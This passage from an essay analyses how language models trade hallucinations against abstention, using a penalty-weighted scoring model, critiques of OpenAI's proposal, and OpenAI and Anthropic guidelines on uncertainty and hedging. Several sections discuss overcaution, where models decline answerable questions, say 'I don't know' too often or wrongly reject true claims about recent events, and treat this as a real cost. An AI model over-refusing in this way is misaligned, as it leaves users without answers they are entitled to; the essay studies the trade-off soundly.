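Going from 50% to 90% recall gains 40 facts and adds about 3 falsehoods, which is worthwhile if L is below about 13. Going from 90% to full recall also adds about 3 falsehoods but gains only 10 facts, so it is worthwhile only if L is below about 3.3. Of the three options, full recall is therefore best when L is below 3.3, 90% recall when L is between 3.3 and 13, and 50% recall when L is above 13. A developer who could choose any point on the frontier would aim for about 97% recall at L = 3 and 79% at L = 9.

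If users ask about three non-facts for every fact, each falsehood the model is prone to accept does three times as much damage relative to the facts, so both break-even points fall to a third of their earlier values.

| Share of questions about non-facts | Full recall is best below | 50% recall is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | L = 30 | L = 116 |
| 50% | L = 3.3 | L = 13 |
| 75% | L = 1.1 | L = 4.3 |
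| 90% | L = 0.37 | L = 1.4 |

A tool for checking a careful writer's drafts would belong near the top of this table, and one for checking rumours near the bottom. The same model could reject too many claims for the first use and accept too many for the second.

A model with the scores that log-loss favours can't reach the 90% row by raising its threshold. At L = 9, its best score would be 44, from accepting every fact, while a model trained to reach 90% recall would score 61.

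Weighting recall heavily may also waste memory. If it reduced the stored information by 13–24%, as in Guo and Li's small networks, a model with full recall would accept 9–12% of non-facts instead of 6.25%. A model that kept its 4 bits but had only 90% recall would then be better at any L above about 1.7 for a 13% reduction, or above about 1.1 for a 24% reduction.

### False claims and unknown claims

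In this example, rejecting a fact scores zero. That is reasonable if rejecting a claim means saying "I don't know". If the model responds that a true claim is false, that is also an error and should carry the penalty L. With this change and equal numbers of facts and non-facts, full recall is the best of the three options at every value of L. At L = 5, for instance, it still scores 69, while 90% recall scores 24.

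A model that has stored April 1 as Mia Holdner's birthday can reasonably call August 29 false, because she has only one birthday. If it has stored nothing about her, it has no grounds for calling any date false. The closed-world assumption treats both cases the same, counting every unseen claim as a non-fact. Training a chatbot on this assumption would teach it to score all 365 dates at zero for a person it knows nothing about, although one of them must be right.

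Calling every unseen claim false does little harm for birthdays, since a randomly chosen date is almost always wrong. It does much more harm for recent events. Suppose users ask about 100 news reports published after the model's training data ended, and 80 are true. A model that calls them all false is wrong 80 times, while one that says it has no information is never wrong. Rare facts can cause the same problem, because someone who asks about an obscure village usually has a reason to think it exists.

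Developers can avoid this by training the model to reject wrong dates for people whose birthdays are in the text, and to say "I don't know" about people whose birthdays aren't. They should reserve rejection for questions with one right answer, since knowing three of a novelist's books doesn't justify rejecting a fourth.

### Replies to OpenAI's proposal

In a Substack post on OpenAI's article, Russ Abbott objects that developers train language models to produce fluent language, not valid statements. On this view, penalising confident errors is inconsistent with the purpose of training. Abbott is right about pretraining, but post-training already rewards much more than fluency, and post-training methods such as TruthRL have removed many errors while losing few correct answers.

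A Hacker News user, meshugaas, raised a more practical objection. Quoted in InfoQ (2025), the user said OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini meant that more than half of its responses would be "I don't know", and that "Nobody would use something that did that". But the figure comes from SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult benchmark, so it greatly overstates how often the model would decline to answer in ordinary use.

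Still, some users lose patience. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on people who used AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research that declines to answer when it lacks evidence. They generally welcomed this behavior in high-stakes work such as drafting policy, and some took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research. But one said they would just use Google if AVA kept saying "I don't know".

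Another participant kept rephrasing questions until AVA gave results. Rephrasing makes sense if the original wording missed a relevant document, but it can also lead a model to guess when it should abstain. If a model guesses at an unknown fact one time in ten, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one guess.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on abstention. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models can't separate their correct answers from their wrong ones well enough. A standard measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. In the research they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for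 factual questions.

They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% of all questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Per hundred questions, it loses 39 correct answers to avoid 20 errors, which is worthwhile only if L, the penalty for an error, is above about 2. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, which would be worthwhile only if L were above about 1.

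These figures are a good argument against trying to eliminate errors through abstention, but a weaker one against abstaining at all. If a calibrated model withholds only answers with 30% confidence, it avoids seven errors for every three correct answers it loses, whatever its AUROC. It loses more correct answers per error avoided as it starts to withhold answers that are more likely to be right.

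Yona and colleagues also plotted leading models' results on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and found that none combined high accuracy with very few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon has since come closer to doing so on AA-Omniscience, though how often it over-refuses is unknown.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition ranks the outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Scoring errors and abstentions equally contradicts this ranking. But the ranking doesn't determine how much worse an error is than an abstention, so penalties of 0.1 and 100 would both fit it. OpenAI also asks for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm, which implies that the penalty should vary with the potential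 harm.

One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5, a procedure that converts any text into a string of 32 characters. The result for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it and should state it without hedging. OpenAI considers it a minor flaw to add "If I remember correctly" to the right string. For "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool to compute the string. Giving a wrong string breaks the guideline even if the model hedges.

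OpenAI doesn't want models to give up too easily either. A model that replies only that a difficult mathematics problem is too hard breaks the guidelines. It would be better to try several approaches before admitting failure.

The 2025 document lists outdated information as a separate cause of uncertainty. A model asked for the population of Paraguay should search for a recent estimate instead of stating an old census figure as current. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A premise can be unsupported without being false, and closed-world training would remove this distinction.

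Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. It doesn't rank right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but it says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It also counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if Claude gives them to avoid controversy or placate people. These last two points are mainly about harmful requests and sensitive opinions, but they imply that declining a factual question has a downside too.

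Commercial pressure can discourage caution. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing, partly in response to user feedback. Removing unnecessary caveats is consistent with the Model Spec. But users often can't tell which caveats are necessary, so a developer who relies on their complaints could also remove useful warnings.

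### Hedged answers

Yona and colleagues propose that models should express uncertainty instead of choosing between a confident answer and none. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. The hedge should reflect how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will therefore still state it with confidence.

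Changing the definition doesn't reduce the number of false statements, so the proposal is only an improvement if people treat hedged answers differently. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −3. These are the results for the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71:

| Policy | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Score per 100 questions |
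|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything confidently | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold doubtful answers | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Hedge doubtful answers | 36 | 5 | 39 | 20 | 42 |

Hedging scores highest here because about two thirds of the doubtful answers are right. With these values, a model should hedge when it is between 38% and 93% likely to be right, answer plainly above that range and decline below it. But if users ignored the hedges, the score would fall back to zero. In general, hedging is useful only if it reduces the harm of wrong answers by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of right ones. Hedging on an MD5 string probably fails this test, because running a tool is easier than checking a doubtful string.

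Some evidence suggests that people respond to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged messages from an AI in a placement task. Hedged messages were among the types that led to the best decisions. They also lowered the average rating of how likely the AI was to be correct, from 77.6 out of 100 with generic messages to 56.1. Generic messages led people to accept almost everything, but people found the interaction smoother with them than with hedged ones. A developer who relied on users' impressions might therefore choose generic messages, even though they led to worse decisions.

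The bigger problem is that current models hedge badly unless asked about their confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and that their wording separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. From these figures, about 44 of every 100 attempted answers were wrong. Withholding every hedged answer would have removed 11 of those errors, along with 6 correct answers.

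Models were no better at signalling when they were guessing what a question meant. Some prompts left out information needed to identify the person or thing they asked about, and 52% of the answers to them were wrong. Only 27 of 471 such answers began by stating an assumption or mentioning the missing context.

These results concern spontaneous hedging, and a model's internal confidence may be more informative than its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore see room for training to improve the wording. But better wording can't add information that the model lacks. With an AUROC of 0.71, many hedged answers will be right and some confident ones will be wrong, even if the model reports its confidence faithfully.

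### Caution that follows the stakes

Another option is to make the model more cautious where errors do more harm. In the example with 4 bits per fact, suppose half of the users have an L of 1 and the other half an L of 20. Giving everyone 90% recall produces an average score of 56, the best of the three fixed options. Giving full recall to the first group and 50% recall to the second would raise the average to 71, but would probably require two differently trained models.

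Developers can state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, as in the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose, but this helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. *I-CALM* (2026) uses incentives to encourage a model to abstain when its confidence is low, without changing the model. Training can make models follow such instructions more closely, but the models that He and colleagues trained with confidence targets did much worse on factual recall than on mathematics.

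When a model gives its confidence in an answer, the user can decide whether to act on it, and the user often knows more about the stakes. An answer that is 66% likely to be right is worth acting on when L is below about 2, so the same response can serve people with very different needs. Everyday phrases are less useful because "I think" could mean 60% or 90%, and a user with an L of 5 should act only if the answer is at least 83% likely to be right. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidelines, models should nevertheless use such phrases by default and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.
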